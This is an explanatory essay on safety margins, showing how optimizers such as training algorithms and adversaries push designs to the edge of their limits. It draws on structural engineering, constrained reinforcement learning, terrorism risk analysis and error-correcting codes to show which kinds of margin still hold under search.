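# Why fixed safety margins fail against optimizers that search the boundary, and which margins hold

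## How margins are sized against chance, and what a search changes

A safety margin is the gap designers leave between a system's written boundary, the limit it is allowed to reach, and its true boundary, the point at which it fails. Engineers build a bridge to carry more than the heaviest traffic they expect. Its written boundary is the load limit in the building code or on the sign by the road, and its true boundary is the load at which the steel gives way. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft farther apart than they need to be to avoid a collision.

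Designers size most margins against random loads, such as storms, flaws in materials and noise in measurements. A random load is a stress whose size does not depend on where the system is weak. For example, a gale blows no harder on a bridge with a cracked weld. The standard theory of margins relies on this independence, usually without anyone stating it.

The fact stops holding once an optimizer is involved. An optimizer is any process that compares options and picks those scoring highest, such as a training algorithm, an AI agent, a firm looking for a way round a rule, or an attacker. It need not be clever or hostile. If the high scores lie near the boundary, an optimizer will keep arriving there by whichever route has the thinnest margin. The problem occurs in error-correcting codes, image classifiers, language models, export controls and ciphers. Structural engineering is a good place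 to begin because engineers have written down their assumptions.

### What engineers want a margin to cover

A safety factor is the load at which a part fails divided by the load it carries, while a safety margin is the difference between the two. A beam that fails at a load of 190 and carries 100 has a safety factor of 1.9 and a safety margin of 90. In *Safe Design*, Sven Ove Hansson (2006) traces the numerical safety factor to the second half of the nineteenth century, when a German railway engineer recommended a factor of 2 for parts under tension. Before that, builders added extra strength without using a numerical factor.

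According to the standard accounts that Hansson collects, engineers want the factor to make up for five things:

- loads higher than anyone foresaw
- materials worse than anyone foresaw
- an imperfect theory of how the structure fails
- ways of failing that nobody knows about
- human error, for instance in the design

Loads and materials vary, and with enough data an engineer can describe the variation with a probability distribution. The other items are mistakes in the engineer's own knowledge. Hansson points out that it would be hard to adjust a calculation for the possibility that it is wrong. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that safety factors remain indispensable for such dangers, to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability.

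The safety factors engineers use cover only some risks. *The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft*, a NASA presentation by Modlin and Zipay (2014), lists what the usual aircraft factor of 1.5 covers: flight loads above the design limit, deflections above that limit, and parts that come out thinner than the stress analysis assumed. The risks it lists as not covered include modelling errors, bad design and variation in materials, which has its own statistical rules. European and American practice for buildings also leaves out blunders. The new European code makes no allowance for gross human errors and relies on checking and supervision to catch them, as its committee chairman Paolo Formichi (2025) notes in *EN 1990 Eurocode*.

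So the same safety factor can provide quite different levels of protection, and it was not always derived from a calculation. Modlin and Zipay report that the 1.5 factor had no statistical justification when the US Air Corps adopted it in the early 1930s. Engineers kept it because aircraft built to roughly that factor were flying safely. In toxicology, two US Food and Drug Administration officials proposed in 1954 that regulators divide the dose that does animals no harm by 100. Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors* describes the later rationale as a factor of 10 for the difference between animals and people and another 10 for differences among people.

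A good track record is evidence that a margin holds, but only under the kinds of conditions that produced the record. For aircraft, those were variations in weather, piloting and metal. Even under those conditions, the margin is sometimes too small. In 1966, a gust far above the design limit broke up a Boeing 707 near Gotemba, Japan.

### The reliability index

Where the data allow it, engineers can do better than a rule of thumb. Take a structure whose strength and load both vary at random. Failure happens when load exceeds strength, so the quantity to watch is the gap between them, strength minus load. The average gap is the average strength minus the average load. If the two vary independently, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add. The reliability index, written β, is the number of standard deviations between the average gap and zero:

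β = (mean strength − mean load) / √(variance of strength + variance of load)

Suppose strength averages 190 with a standard deviation of 15, and load averages 100 with a standard deviation of 20. The average gap is 90, and its standard deviation is √(225 + 400) = 25, so β = 90/25 = 3.6. If both quantities are normally distributed, the chance of failure is the area under the bell curve more than 3.6 standard deviations below the mean, or about 1 in 6,000.

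The central target in the Eurocodes, the European building standards, is β = 3.8 over a design life of 50 years, a failure chance of about 1 in 14,000, though national authorities may choose a different target. According to Formichi, multiplying permanent loads by 1.35 and variable loads, such as wind and snow, by 1.5 meets the target on average. The structure in the example falls a little short, but raising its average strength by less than 3%, from 190 to 195, brings β to 3.8 and more than halves the risk of failure.

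That steepness makes margins an efficient protection against chance. In a 2016 textbook chapter, the engineer Jaroslav Mencik gives the example of a steel rod 20 millimetres thick that has a 21 percent chance of breaking under its load. Thickening it to 25 millimetres takes a little over 50 percent more steel and cuts the chance to 1 in 10,000, about a two-thousandfold reduction.

These margins are somewhat less precise than they appear. *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023) reports the reliability index for 810 design situations covering the main materials and loads. One standard set of safety factors produced values from 2.4 to 4.5, or failure probabilities from about 1 in 120 to about 1 in 300,000. The paper also notes that two decades of use have brought no reports of higher failure rates from the code's laxer options.

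US snow loads show how a margin can be calculated from a target failure rate. Structure magazine's *What Has Changed and Why?* explains that the current US standard aims for a reliability index (β) of 3.0, or about 3 failures per 100,000 structures a year. (The two figures agree if the index refers to 50 years.) Researchers fitted distributions to snow measurements from nearly 8,000 places, then extrapolated, because the records cover well under 150 years and the target is a yearly failure rate of roughly 1 in 30,000. Baltimore's design ground snow load rose from 40 pounds per square foot, including the safety factor, to 60. The city usually gets little lasting snow, but it has had a few enormous snowfalls, and those determine the design load.

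Data are also scarcest at the far end of the distribution. Hansson describes a problem called distribution arbitrariness, in which test results on a material often fit two different curves equally well. The choice of curve hardly matters near the middle of the distribution, but the curves can differ enormously in the tails. This is tolerable for random loads because they seldom reach the tails.

Engineers use optimizers too. *Industrial Application of Multidisciplinary Design Optimization with Uncertainties* (Sapin, Cousin and colleagues, 2026) describes work with Airbus on a pair of telecommunication satellites launched together. The program looked for the design with the longest working life, subject to limits on launch mass, propellant and the time taken to reach orbit. Such a program tends to push a design up against some limit, because slack there is unused performance. A design exactly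 on a limit will break it about half the time when symmetric noise is added.

The usual fix is to tighten the limits by a preset margin and rerun the program. Sapin and colleagues instead required the optimizer to keep the probability of breaking each limit below a set value. This gave up 66 percent less performance than preset margins did, and the design still met its limits with high probability. But the optimizer could change only the design, not the noise. The noise consisted of 18 random quantities, including weighing errors and variations in thruster efficiency, whose spreads the engineers had fixed in advance.

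### Letting something choose the error

A normally distributed error exceeds five standard deviations about once in 3.5 million draws. A five-sigma margin is therefore very safe against a single draw, but a searcher makes many draws and keeps the largest error.

The chance that one normally distributed error exceeds t standard deviations shrinks roughly like e^(−t²/2). With n independent draws, the expected number beyond t is roughly n times that. This number drops to about one when t = √(2 ln n), so the largest error found grows roughly as σ√(2 ln n), where σ is the standard deviation and ln the natural logarithm. Duke University's course notes *Limit State, Reliability Index, and Safety Factors* (2026) list failure probabilities with their matching reliability indices. The index listed for a probability of 1/n is the number of standard deviations that a blind search exceeds once, on average,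 in n tries.

| Independent tries | Height passed once on average, in standard deviations | √(2 ln n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.09 | 3.72 |
| 10,000 | 3.71 | 4.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.75 | 5.26 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 5.99 | 6.44 |

The formula's values are somewhat too high, but it correctly shows that the height grows slowly with the number of tries, which helps the defender. A blind searcher has to raise the number of tries to the fourth power to double the height in the formula. Going from a thousand tries to a billion less than doubles it.

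Someone who could inspect 10,000 independent copies of the structure with β = 3.6, each under its own random load, would have about an 80 percent chance of finding one that fails. The structure has a pointwise margin, which is large enough for one option chosen without regard to its error. The owner of 10,000 copies needs a uniform margin, which is large enough for every option within the searcher's reach simultaneously. For a million copies, keeping the chance of even one failure to the Eurocode's 1 in 14,000 requires a β of about 6.4. With the same spreads, average strength has to rise from 195 to 260, a fairly modest increase of one third for protection against a million blind tries.

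This slow growth depends on the errors following a normal distribution, however. If the distribution is heavy-tailed, extreme values are far more common and the largest error can grow much faster. Suppose the chance of exceeding x falls only as 1/x³. Then the largest error is about 10 in a thousand tries and about 100 in a million, a tenfold increase, whereas under a normal distribution it grows by about half. Engineers mostly lack the data to tell which kind of tail they face, and the search stays in the part of the distribution where the two differ.

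Blind search is also the weakest kind. A hypothetical system has 100 switches, each of which adds one unit of error in one position and subtracts one in the other. When the switches are set at random, the total error averages zero with a standard deviation of 10, so a margin of 50 is five standard deviations, and random settings reach it about once in 3.5 million tries. A searcher that flips one switch at a time and keeps only the flips that raise the total needs about 50 flips to reach 50 from an ordinary setting. After at most 100 flips, it has every switch in the bad position and a total error of 100, which is ten standard deviations out. A blind searcher would need about 10³⁰ tries to hit that setting.

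The system was the same in both searches, but the second searcher learned something from every try, and small gains added up. If the system reported only pass or fail, the searcher would learn nothing from most single flips. If each setting's error were unrelated to its neighbours' errors, finding a good setting wouldn't help the searcher find a better one. A few dozen tries with good feedback can do more damage than millions without it, so the number of tries is only a rough guide to optimization pressure, which is how strongly a process selects among options. Researchers on language models often measure this pressure by KL divergence, which tracks how far selection has moved a probability distribution.

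Many optimizers select for error without aiming at it, because they maximize a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the true goal. An option's proxy error is its score minus its true value, so picking the highest score favours options with large positive errors as well as good ones. If value and error are independent and normal, with equal spreads, then on average half of the winner's lead over the typical option is error and the other half is real. Goodhart's law says that a measure that tracked a goal tends to stop tracking it once someone optimizes the measure. How badly the tracking fails depends on the tails of the error distribution and on how strongly the measure is optimized.

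### Spending a defence budget when the threat can choose

People who protect ports, power grids and cities faced the same difference between chance and search when deciding where to spend, since they usually cannot widen every margin.

*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) gives a mathematical solution for dividing a limited budget among many sites when damage falls linearly with spending. The best policy is to concentrate the money on the sites where it does the most good if the threat is chance, but to spread it to reduce damage at the most vulnerable sites if the threat is an adversary. Neither policy matches the common practice of dividing a budget proportionally.

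Suppose two sites would each suffer damage of 100 if struck. Each unit of spending cuts the damage by 4 at the first site and by 6 at the second, and there are 10 units to spend. If lightning is equally likely to strike either site, all 10 units should go to the second. That leaves damages of 100 and 40, an average of 70. But an attacker would strike the first site and do 100. Spending 6 units on the first site and 4 on the second leaves damage of 76 at both. This raises the average damage from lightning from 70 to 76, but lowers the damage an attacker can do from 100 to 76.

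Brown and Cox (2011) criticized the method itself in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. Probabilistic risk assessment, developed largely for nuclear reactor accidents, multiplies the probability of an event by the probability that it causes harm and by the size of the harm. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, the US Department of Homeland Security adopted it for terrorism, using experts' estimates of the probability of attack.

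There is a reasonable case for using probabilities to assess terrorism risk. Brown and Cox report that Barry Ezell and colleagues argued in 2010 that expected consequences are a useful first indicator of that risk. Ezell and colleagues held that every probability depends on what the assessor currently knows, and that it makes no fundamental difference whether the assessor is judging a pump or a person. Agencies also need some way to rank risks when they decide how to spend their budgets.

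Brown and Cox reply that an attacker, unlike a pump, can read the assessment and respond to it. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker avoids the top two because he thinks they are too well defended and the bottom two because he thinks they are too hard. He picks the third, so the ranking is wrong because he responded to it. If he instead trusts the experts and picks whichever attack they rank first, a random ranking would have been just as accurate.

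Keeping the assessment secret does not solve the problem, as their main example shows. An attacker can choose plan A, with a 30 percent chance of success, or plan B, with a 60 percent chance. Without a defense, either plan kills a million people if it succeeds. The defender can guard heavily against one plan, cutting its death toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting the death toll of either to 200,000. Under the conventional analysis, the attacker chooses B, so the defender should guard heavily against B.

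But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. There is a 60 percent chance that he learns it will, and uses it. Otherwise he uses A, which still has a 30 percent chance of working. In this case, guarding B saves 540,000 lives on average, and guarding both lightly saves 576,000. If he can test both plans, the gap widens. The expected deaths below follow from Brown and Cox's figures.

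| Defence | Attacker learns nothing decisive | Attacker can test B | Attacker can test A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy on B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Heavy on A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Light on both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

The conventional answer is right in the first column, as Brown and Cox acknowledge. But a defender who does not know which column applies cannot settle on one probability for each attack. Brown and Cox recommend that she list the probabilities consistent with what she knows and choose the defence whose worst expected loss is smallest, which here means guarding both lightly. If the attacker turns out to know nothing useful, this choice adds 60,000 expected deaths.

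More data on past attacks may not help either. In another of their invented examples, type B attacks are easier for everybody. Elite attackers succeeded 50 percent of the time with type A and 91 percent with type B, and ordinary attackers 5 percent with A and 10 percent with B. Yet overall, A succeeded 46 percent of the time and B only 11 percent, because the elite had almost always chosen A. A defender who strengthens A because of these totals pushes attackers towards B, which works about twice as well.

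These made-up cases show that the method can fail, but not how often it does. In fairness to probability, a defender who knew that the attacker could test plan B would put the chance of plan A at 40 percent, and expected-value reasoning would then recommend the light defence of both. The mistake was to leave out what the attacker could learn. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model this with decision trees or game trees, and they want more of it. They object to using an expert's single number to represent the attacker's choice, and they seem right, because that number depends on a search that has not happened yet.

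A margin's width is therefore not much use unless you know what its designers sized it against, what then searched it, and how far it held.

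## A controller trained to earn reward under a cost limit

Optimizers tend to push designs up against their limits, as the satellite program did. Researchers in one branch of machine learning have proved this as a theorem.

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program observes a situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the program's policy, the rule that assigns actions (or probabilities of actions) to situations, so that it earns more. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which counts events the designers want to keep rare, such as a robot entering a hazardous area. The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost is at most a limit d:

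maximize J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, J_r(π) is its expected total reward, and J_c(π) is its expected total cost. Both totals usually weight later steps slightly less than earlier ones.

The limit applies to the average cost per episode, so a policy with an expected cost of 25 may incur 10 in one episode and 40 in the next. The true boundary here is therefore a true expected cost of d, and crossing it means harm happens more often than the designers accepted.

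### Why the best policy spends the whole budget

Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove the boundary theorem for this problem in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose there are finitely many situations and actions, at least one policy meets the cost limit d, and no policy that would be best without the limit meets it. Then every best policy within the limit has an expected cost of exactly d.

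The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the cost limit is 25 and the best policy within it is a cautious one with a reward of 10 and a cost of 20. Suppose also that a reckless policy has the highest reward of any policy, 30, but a cost of 60.

1. The reckless policy must earn strictly more than the cautious one. If they tied, the cautious policy would be a best policy overall that also meets the limit, and the theorem assumes there is none.
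2. Before each episode, toss a biased coin. Follow the reckless policy with probability λ and the cautious one otherwise. The expected reward and cost of this mixture are weighted averages of the two policies' figures.
3. Set λ to 1/8. The expected cost is 7/8 × 20 + 1/8 × 60 = 25, which meets the limit. The expected reward is 7/8 × 10 + 1/8 × 30 = 12.5, which beats 10.
4. So the cautious policy was not the best one within the limit after all.

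The same argument works for any policy whose expected cost is below the limit, since a small enough λ keeps the mixture within it. The mixture is not an ordinary policy, because its actions depend on the earlier coin toss as well as the current situation. But a standard result guarantees an ordinary policy that takes each action in each situation as often, on average, as the mixture does, and so has the same expected reward and cost.

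The theorem applies to the best of all possible policies. It extends to a neural network only if the network can match that policy's reward, and even then training may get stuck at a worse policy.

Fan and colleagues also work out what a little unused budget is worth. Let g_r be the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises reward fastest, and g_c the direction that raises cost fastest. If a policy is |δ| under the limit and spends a fraction β of that slack by moving along g_c, its reward changes by about

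β|δ| × ⟨g_r, g_c⟩ / ‖g_c‖²

The last factor is the reward gained per unit of cost. If it is 0.5, a policy that is 5 units under the cost limit and uses four-fifths of that slack gains about 2 units of reward and is still 1 unit under the limit. This approximation holds for small amounts of slack, and using slack increases reward only if the direction that increases cost partly agrees with the direction that increases reward.

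Fan and colleagues designed their training method to bring cost to the limit. One part of each update raises reward while leaving cost roughly unchanged, and the other moves cost towards d, lowering it when it is above d and raising it when it is below. They tested the method on a simulated navigation task from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, in which a simple robot must reach a goal while avoiding hazards. It earned more reward than two other methods and kept its cost near the limit, while their costs settled well below it. This was a single task, and the results are presented only as training curves.

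*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) reports results for a similar navigation task from the same benchmark, with a cost limit of 25. Of ten algorithms, five finished under the limit, with costs between 22.0 and 24.8, and five finished over it, with costs between 25.1 and 30.8. The paper's own method earned a reward of 23.8 at a cost of 23.7, and the older Constrained Policy Optimization earned 22.6 at a cost of 26.9. Training does not always end near the limit, though. On a hopping robot, the paper's method earned the highest reward of any that met the limit, at a cost of only 7.1.

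### What a margin has to cover

A training algorithm can't measure a policy's true expected cost, so it estimates it from a sample of episodes or with a learned model. The practical version of Fan and colleagues' method therefore drives the estimated cost to the limit d. If the estimate is too low, the true cost exceeds d by the same amount.

The usual remedy is constraint tightening, which means enforcing a limit of d − m on the estimated cost. The written boundary is now d − m, the true boundary is still d, and m is the safety margin. But the boundary theorem applies to the tightened limit as well. As long as some policy can meet it and the limit still binds, the best policy by the algorithm's own estimates has an estimated cost of exactly d − m. Its true cost is

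d − m + (true cost − estimated cost)

so it stays safe only if its true cost exceeds its estimated cost by no more than m. The optimizer leaves no other slack to absorb a mistake.

*Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (2026) calls an estimate optimistic where the true constraint is stricter than the estimate. Optimistic errors allow unsafe decisions, while pessimistic ones only rule out some good decisions. Optimization favours optimistic errors. Suppose 1,000 policies each have a true cost of 30, against a limit of 25, and the estimates have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. Each policy has a 0.6 percent chance of appearing to meet the limit, so about six of them will. If policies with higher costs earn more reward, those six outscore the policies that do meet the limit, and the algorithm picks one of them. A margin of 2, which requires an estimated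 cost of at most 23, cuts the expected number that pass from six to about 0.2, but with a million such policies, about 230 would still pass.

Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, which Smith and Winkler described in 2006. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that the curse can make itself worse. Aggressive optimization moves a policy away from the situations where data made the estimates reliable, and the larger errors there give the optimizer more to exploit.

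Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) explain in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* that the bias can also build up inside a single policy's cost estimate. Many algorithms estimate an action's cost partly from the lowest estimated cost among the actions available at the next step. Suppose two actions each truly cost 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 9 or 11. The lower estimate is 9 three times out of four, so it averages 9.5. The algorithm uses that figure in its estimate for the previous step, and the errors accumulate. Gao and colleagues compared the estimates of two established methods with average costs over 1,000 episodes and found that both consistently underestimated the true cost.

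Their remedy, which adds to the estimated cost near states where the robot had previously got into trouble, reduced violations. Adding a fixed amount everywhere instead worked less well. It lowered reward, and adding 5 led to more violations than adding 3. This was a single experiment and the difference may be partly noise, but it is a reason not to assume that a bigger fixed margin is always safer.

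A fixed margin also protects some policies less than others. A margin of 3 covers three standard errors if the standard error of a policy's estimated cost is 1, but only one if it is 3. An optimizer can therefore gain by moving towards policies whose costs are more uncertain. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) describes a rule that removes this incentive by setting each strategy's margin in proportion to the estimated uncertainty of its cost.

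When a controller learns while deployed, every intermediate policy is used, so the margin has to hold throughout training. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, start with a wide margin and shrink it as data accumulate. They don't let spare margin in some episodes offset violations in others, as earlier analyses did, because a few severe breaches can do irreversible harm, for example in automated anaesthesia. They shrink the margin no faster than the errors shrink, which keeps total violation nearly constant however long training lasts. The violation bounds for two earlier methods with a comparable convergence guarantee grow almost in proportion to the number of episodes. The proof assumes that some policy stays strictly below the cost limit. It also needs extra terms to damp oscillations during training, which can breach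 a simple margin.

### One policy or a million

Suppose the errors in estimated cost are normally distributed with a known standard deviation, and the designers accept a 1 in 1,000 chance that the error exceeds the margin. A pointwise margin of 3.1 standard deviations is then enough for a single policy chosen before anyone looks at its estimate.

If the optimizer can choose among a million policies, about 1,000 of them have errors too large for the same margin, and any of those is unsafe if the optimizer brings it up to the written boundary. The simplest way to size a uniform margin for all million is to use the union bound, under which the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances. To keep the total at 1 in 1,000, each policy gets a risk of 1 in a billion, which requires a margin of 6.0 standard deviations.

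| Candidate policies | Risk allowed for each | Margin, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 4.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion | 6.0 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 7.0 |

A millionfold increase in candidates less than doubles the margin, because the chance of a larger error falls quickly as the margin grows. Going from 6 to 7 standard deviations cuts that chance by a factor of about 770. With a limit of 25 and a standard deviation of 1, the written boundary drops from 21.9 to 19.0. If each unit of cost earns half a unit of reward, the controller gives up about 1.5 units of reward, which seems reasonable for the added protection.

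The union bound does not require the errors to be independent. Algorithms often evaluate many policies on the same data, which makes the errors correlated. The bound may then be wider than necessary, but it still holds. A better search does not weaken the guarantee, because with 99.9 percent probability no candidate has an error larger than the margin.

*Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (2026) proves a limit on the chance of an unsafe choice by any rule that picks from the candidates passing a safety test. The rule can choose an unsafe candidate only if that candidate's safety bound is wrong and lets it pass. So if all the bounds hold together with 95 percent probability, the chance of an unsafe choice is at most 5 percent, whichever passing candidate the rule picks. This limit is not guaranteed if each bound holds only separately with 95 percent probability.

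In practice, this means dividing an error budget. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026), on recommending clinical actions, splits its budget equally across every test that each candidate policy must pass. With 20 policies and five tests each, a total risk of 5 percent leaves 0.05 percent per test. The researchers fix the list of candidates before looking at the results, and adding more after seeing some fail would require a new argument. This approach also needs a fallback in case every candidate fails. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026), on how many answers a language model should draft before keeping the best, uses a single draft if no larger number passes.

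The modest growth in the table depends on having a limited number of candidates, light-tailed errors and a roughly correct model of the environment.

With four possible actions in each of 100 situations, there are 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, policies (fixed rules for choosing actions). The union bound then requires a margin of about 17 standard deviations. With 10,000 situations it requires more than 160, and probably no policy could meet the tightened limit. A neural network has continuous parameters, so its policies cannot be counted. The union bound overstates the margin needed, because policies that differ in only one situation usually have similar errors. *Near-Optimal Provable Uniform Convergence in Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) studies the largest error over a whole class of policies directly. One of its classes contains only policies close to the one that looks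 best on the data. The largest error is easier to bound over a smaller class, but the guarantee applies only if the optimizer stays inside that class.

The margin has to grow more when errors have heavy tails. If the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x³, the margin that keeps the risk at 1 in 1,000 grows from 10 for one policy to 1,000 for a million.

No multiple of the standard deviation helps if the model fails to predict the danger at all. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives an example with two actions and a cost limit of zero. The safe action has no reward and no cost, while the unsafe one has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The cost predictor's training data doesn't include the unsafe event, so it predicts zero cost for both actions. The algorithm detects the real violations and keeps raising the penalty on predicted cost, but the predicted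 cost is zero, so the penalty has no effect and the policy stays unsafe. A margin can't fix this either, because the two actions have the same predicted cost and any tightening that excludes the unsafe one also excludes the safe one.

### Covering every model or disturbance in a stated set

In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem of counting policies by covering models of the environment instead. Their algorithm draws many random models of how the system might behave and trims them to fit incoming data. It accepts a policy only if the policy's expected cost is at most d − Δ under every model. With enough models, at least one is very likely to be close to the truth everywhere, and the margin Δ covers the remaining difference in cost.

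With probability at least 1 − 2δ, where the designers choose δ, every policy that passes has a true expected cost of at most d in every episode of learning. This guarantee holds for any number of policies, because the margin covers the error in the closest model whichever policy the optimizer picks.

That takes a very accurate model. The margin is

Δ = ζ√n × T²C/σ

where ζ is the largest gap allowed between the closest model and the truth, n the number of state variables, T the number of steps in an episode, C the highest cost per step and σ the standard deviation of the system's noise. Take four state variables, 100 steps, a highest cost of 1 and noise of 0.1. For a margin of 2, one of the sampled models must match the truth to within 0.00001 everywhere. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the number of models required can be large, and report that far fewer are enough in practice. With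 fewer, though, the proof no longer applies.

The guarantee also assumes that the noise is normally distributed and that the prior model's error is within a known bound, under a measure that limits how irregular the error can be. At least one policy must also be safe by some margin under every model that is plausible at the start. These are strong assumptions, but without some prior knowledge nobody could certify any policy as safe.

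In simulations of swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, the algorithm stayed within the cost limit throughout training. A version that checked only the average model broke the limit in both tasks. A neural-network version, trained on recorded drives, stayed safe in three runs on a real remote-controlled race car, while checking only the average estimate led to higher costs.

Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, guard against disturbances chosen by an adversary. At each step, the adversary sees the controller's action and picks the worst disturbance from a finite set. The controller evaluates each action by its worst outcome and learns to use only actions that keep the system in states from which it can avoid failure forever, whatever the adversary does. For a system with finitely many states, and under several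 technical conditions, the paper proves that a controller that has learned to do this stays safe against every sequence of disturbances from the set, provided it starts in one of those states. This guarantee is stronger than a limit on average cost. The method requires designers to specify how far each state is from failure, and the controller must be able to observe the state fully.

Rao and colleagues tested a neural-network version on 11 simulated tasks against a trained adversary, with 1,500 test runs per task. Its highest average cost was 0.03, on a hopping robot, where a standard penalty method averaged 0.97. It sometimes earned less reward. On a two-legged walker, the penalty method earned 38 percent more, but its average cost was 0.25, compared with 0.00 for the neural-network version. As the researchers acknowledge, the strict guarantee does not hold for the neural-network version,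 and a trained adversary may not have found the worst disturbances in the set.

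## Error-correcting codes against random and chosen errors

A controller that stays safe against every disturbance in a stated set may earn less reward. Error-correcting codes give the same kind of guarantee for messages, and coding theorists can state the tradeoff much more exactly.

A code adds extra bits to a message so that the receiver can still read it after some bits have flipped between 0 and 1. The sender turns each message into a longer string, called its codeword, and the receiver picks the codeword closest to the string that arrives. The rate of a code is the number of message bits divided by the number of bits sent, so a code of rate 1/5 sends five bits for each message bit.

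This works only if the codewords are far apart. The distance between two codewords is the number of positions in which they differ, and a code's minimum distance, d, is the smallest distance between any two of its codewords. The minimum distance is the safety margin that the extra bits provide. Only half of it is usable, because if errors move a string more than halfway to another codeword, the receiver chooses the wrong one.

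### Five hundred flips

The simplest error-correcting code repeats each bit. Suppose a sender transmits each of 1,000 bits five times, 500 of the 5,000 transmitted bits flip, and the receiver decodes each original bit by majority vote among its five copies.

If the flips fall at random, each copy has a 10 percent chance of flipping, and the vote goes wrong only if at least three of the five copies flip. The chance of that is

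10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

so about 9 of the 1,000 bits come out wrong. Most of the flips do no harm: about 474 of the 500 fall in groups with only one or two errors, and the vote removes them.

An adversary with 500 flips can flip three copies of one bit, then three copies of the next, and so on, producing 166 wrong bits with two flips left over. That is nearly 20 times as many wrong bits as random flips produce, and the adversary only needs to know which copies belong to the same bit.

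Repetition protects each bit separately, which makes it a poor code against an adversary who chooses which bits to flip. Two messages that differ in a single bit have codewords that differ in only five positions, so the minimum distance is 5, however long the message. The code corrects any two flips in a 5,000-bit codeword, but three flips to copies of the same bit cause a decoding error.

### What the distance guarantees

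A code with a minimum distance of at least 2t + 1 corrects every pattern of t errors. A string with t errors is at distance t from the transmitted codeword. Every other codeword is farther away, because two codewords within t of the same string would be at most 2t apart. The transmitted codeword is therefore always the closest.

This argument does not depend on where the errors came from. There are about 10⁷⁰⁴ ways to flip 500 positions out of 5,000, and a code with a minimum distance of 1,001 corrects all of them. The distance is therefore a uniform margin, and an adversary who flips at most 500 positions gains nothing from a better search. This guarantee requires only a limit on the number of flips, whereas the union bound used for controllers required a count of the candidates and some knowledge of how their errors were distributed.

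Correction is not guaranteed beyond t errors. If the minimum distance is exactly 2t + 1, some two codewords differ in 2t + 1 positions. When the sender transmits one of them, an adversary can flip t + 1 of those positions, which leaves the string closer to the other codeword, so the receiver decodes the wrong message without warning. Random errors are usually harmless well past this point, because few patterns of t + 1 flips bring the string closer to another codeword than to the one sent. Alrabiah and Guruswami (2026) point out in *Binary code rate bounds via classical-quantum channels* that a code can fail on a few error patterns of a given size and still handle nearly all random errors of that size.

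### What the guarantee costs

Claude Shannon founded the theory of random errors in 1948. If each bit flips independently with probability p, the best possible rate is 1 − H(p), where H is the binary entropy function:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The binary entropy H(p) is 0 when no bits flip and rises to 1 when p, the probability that a bit flips, is one half and the received bits are pure noise. For any code rate below 1 − H(p), some codes have a failure probability that shrinks to zero as codewords get longer. For any rate above that limit, every code's failure probability tends to one.

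The formula comes from a counting argument. In a string of n bits, random errors almost always form one of about 2^(H(p)n) patterns. Each codeword needs roughly that many received strings to itself, and there are 2ⁿ strings, so there is room for about 2^(n(1 − H(p))) codewords.

With chosen errors, the receiver can't ignore the unlikely patterns, so the codewords must be more than 2pn apart. The Gilbert-Varshamov bound, from the 1950s, gives a minimum for how many will fit. Suppose we pick any string as the first codeword, strike out every string within 2pn of it, pick the next codeword from the strings that remain, and continue until none are left. Each pick strikes out at most about 2^(H(2p)n) strings, so the code has at least about 2^(n(1 − H(2p))) codewords and a rate of at least 1 − H(2p).

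The formula differs only in that p is doubled, so at any given rate the bound guarantees protection against half as many chosen errors as random ones. With 5,000 transmitted bits and a 1,000-bit message, as in the repetition example, it guarantees that some code has a minimum distance of 1,216 and corrects any 607 flips. That code would correct all 500 of the adversary's flips. The argument proves that such a code exists but gives no practical way to decode it.

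When 11 percent of bits flip, the best rate for random errors is 0.50, while the Gilbert-Varshamov bound guarantees a rate of 0.24 for chosen errors. At those rates, a 1,000-bit message takes about 2,000 transmitted bits against random errors and about 4,200 against chosen ones. At 25 percent, the best rate is 0.19 for random errors and zero for chosen ones. This is because any large code contains two codewords that differ in about half their positions or fewer. An adversary can flip half of those positions, at most about a quarter of the codeword, and leave the receiver midway between two messages. Extra redundancy does not help, because the number of bits the adversary can flip grows with the length of the codeword.

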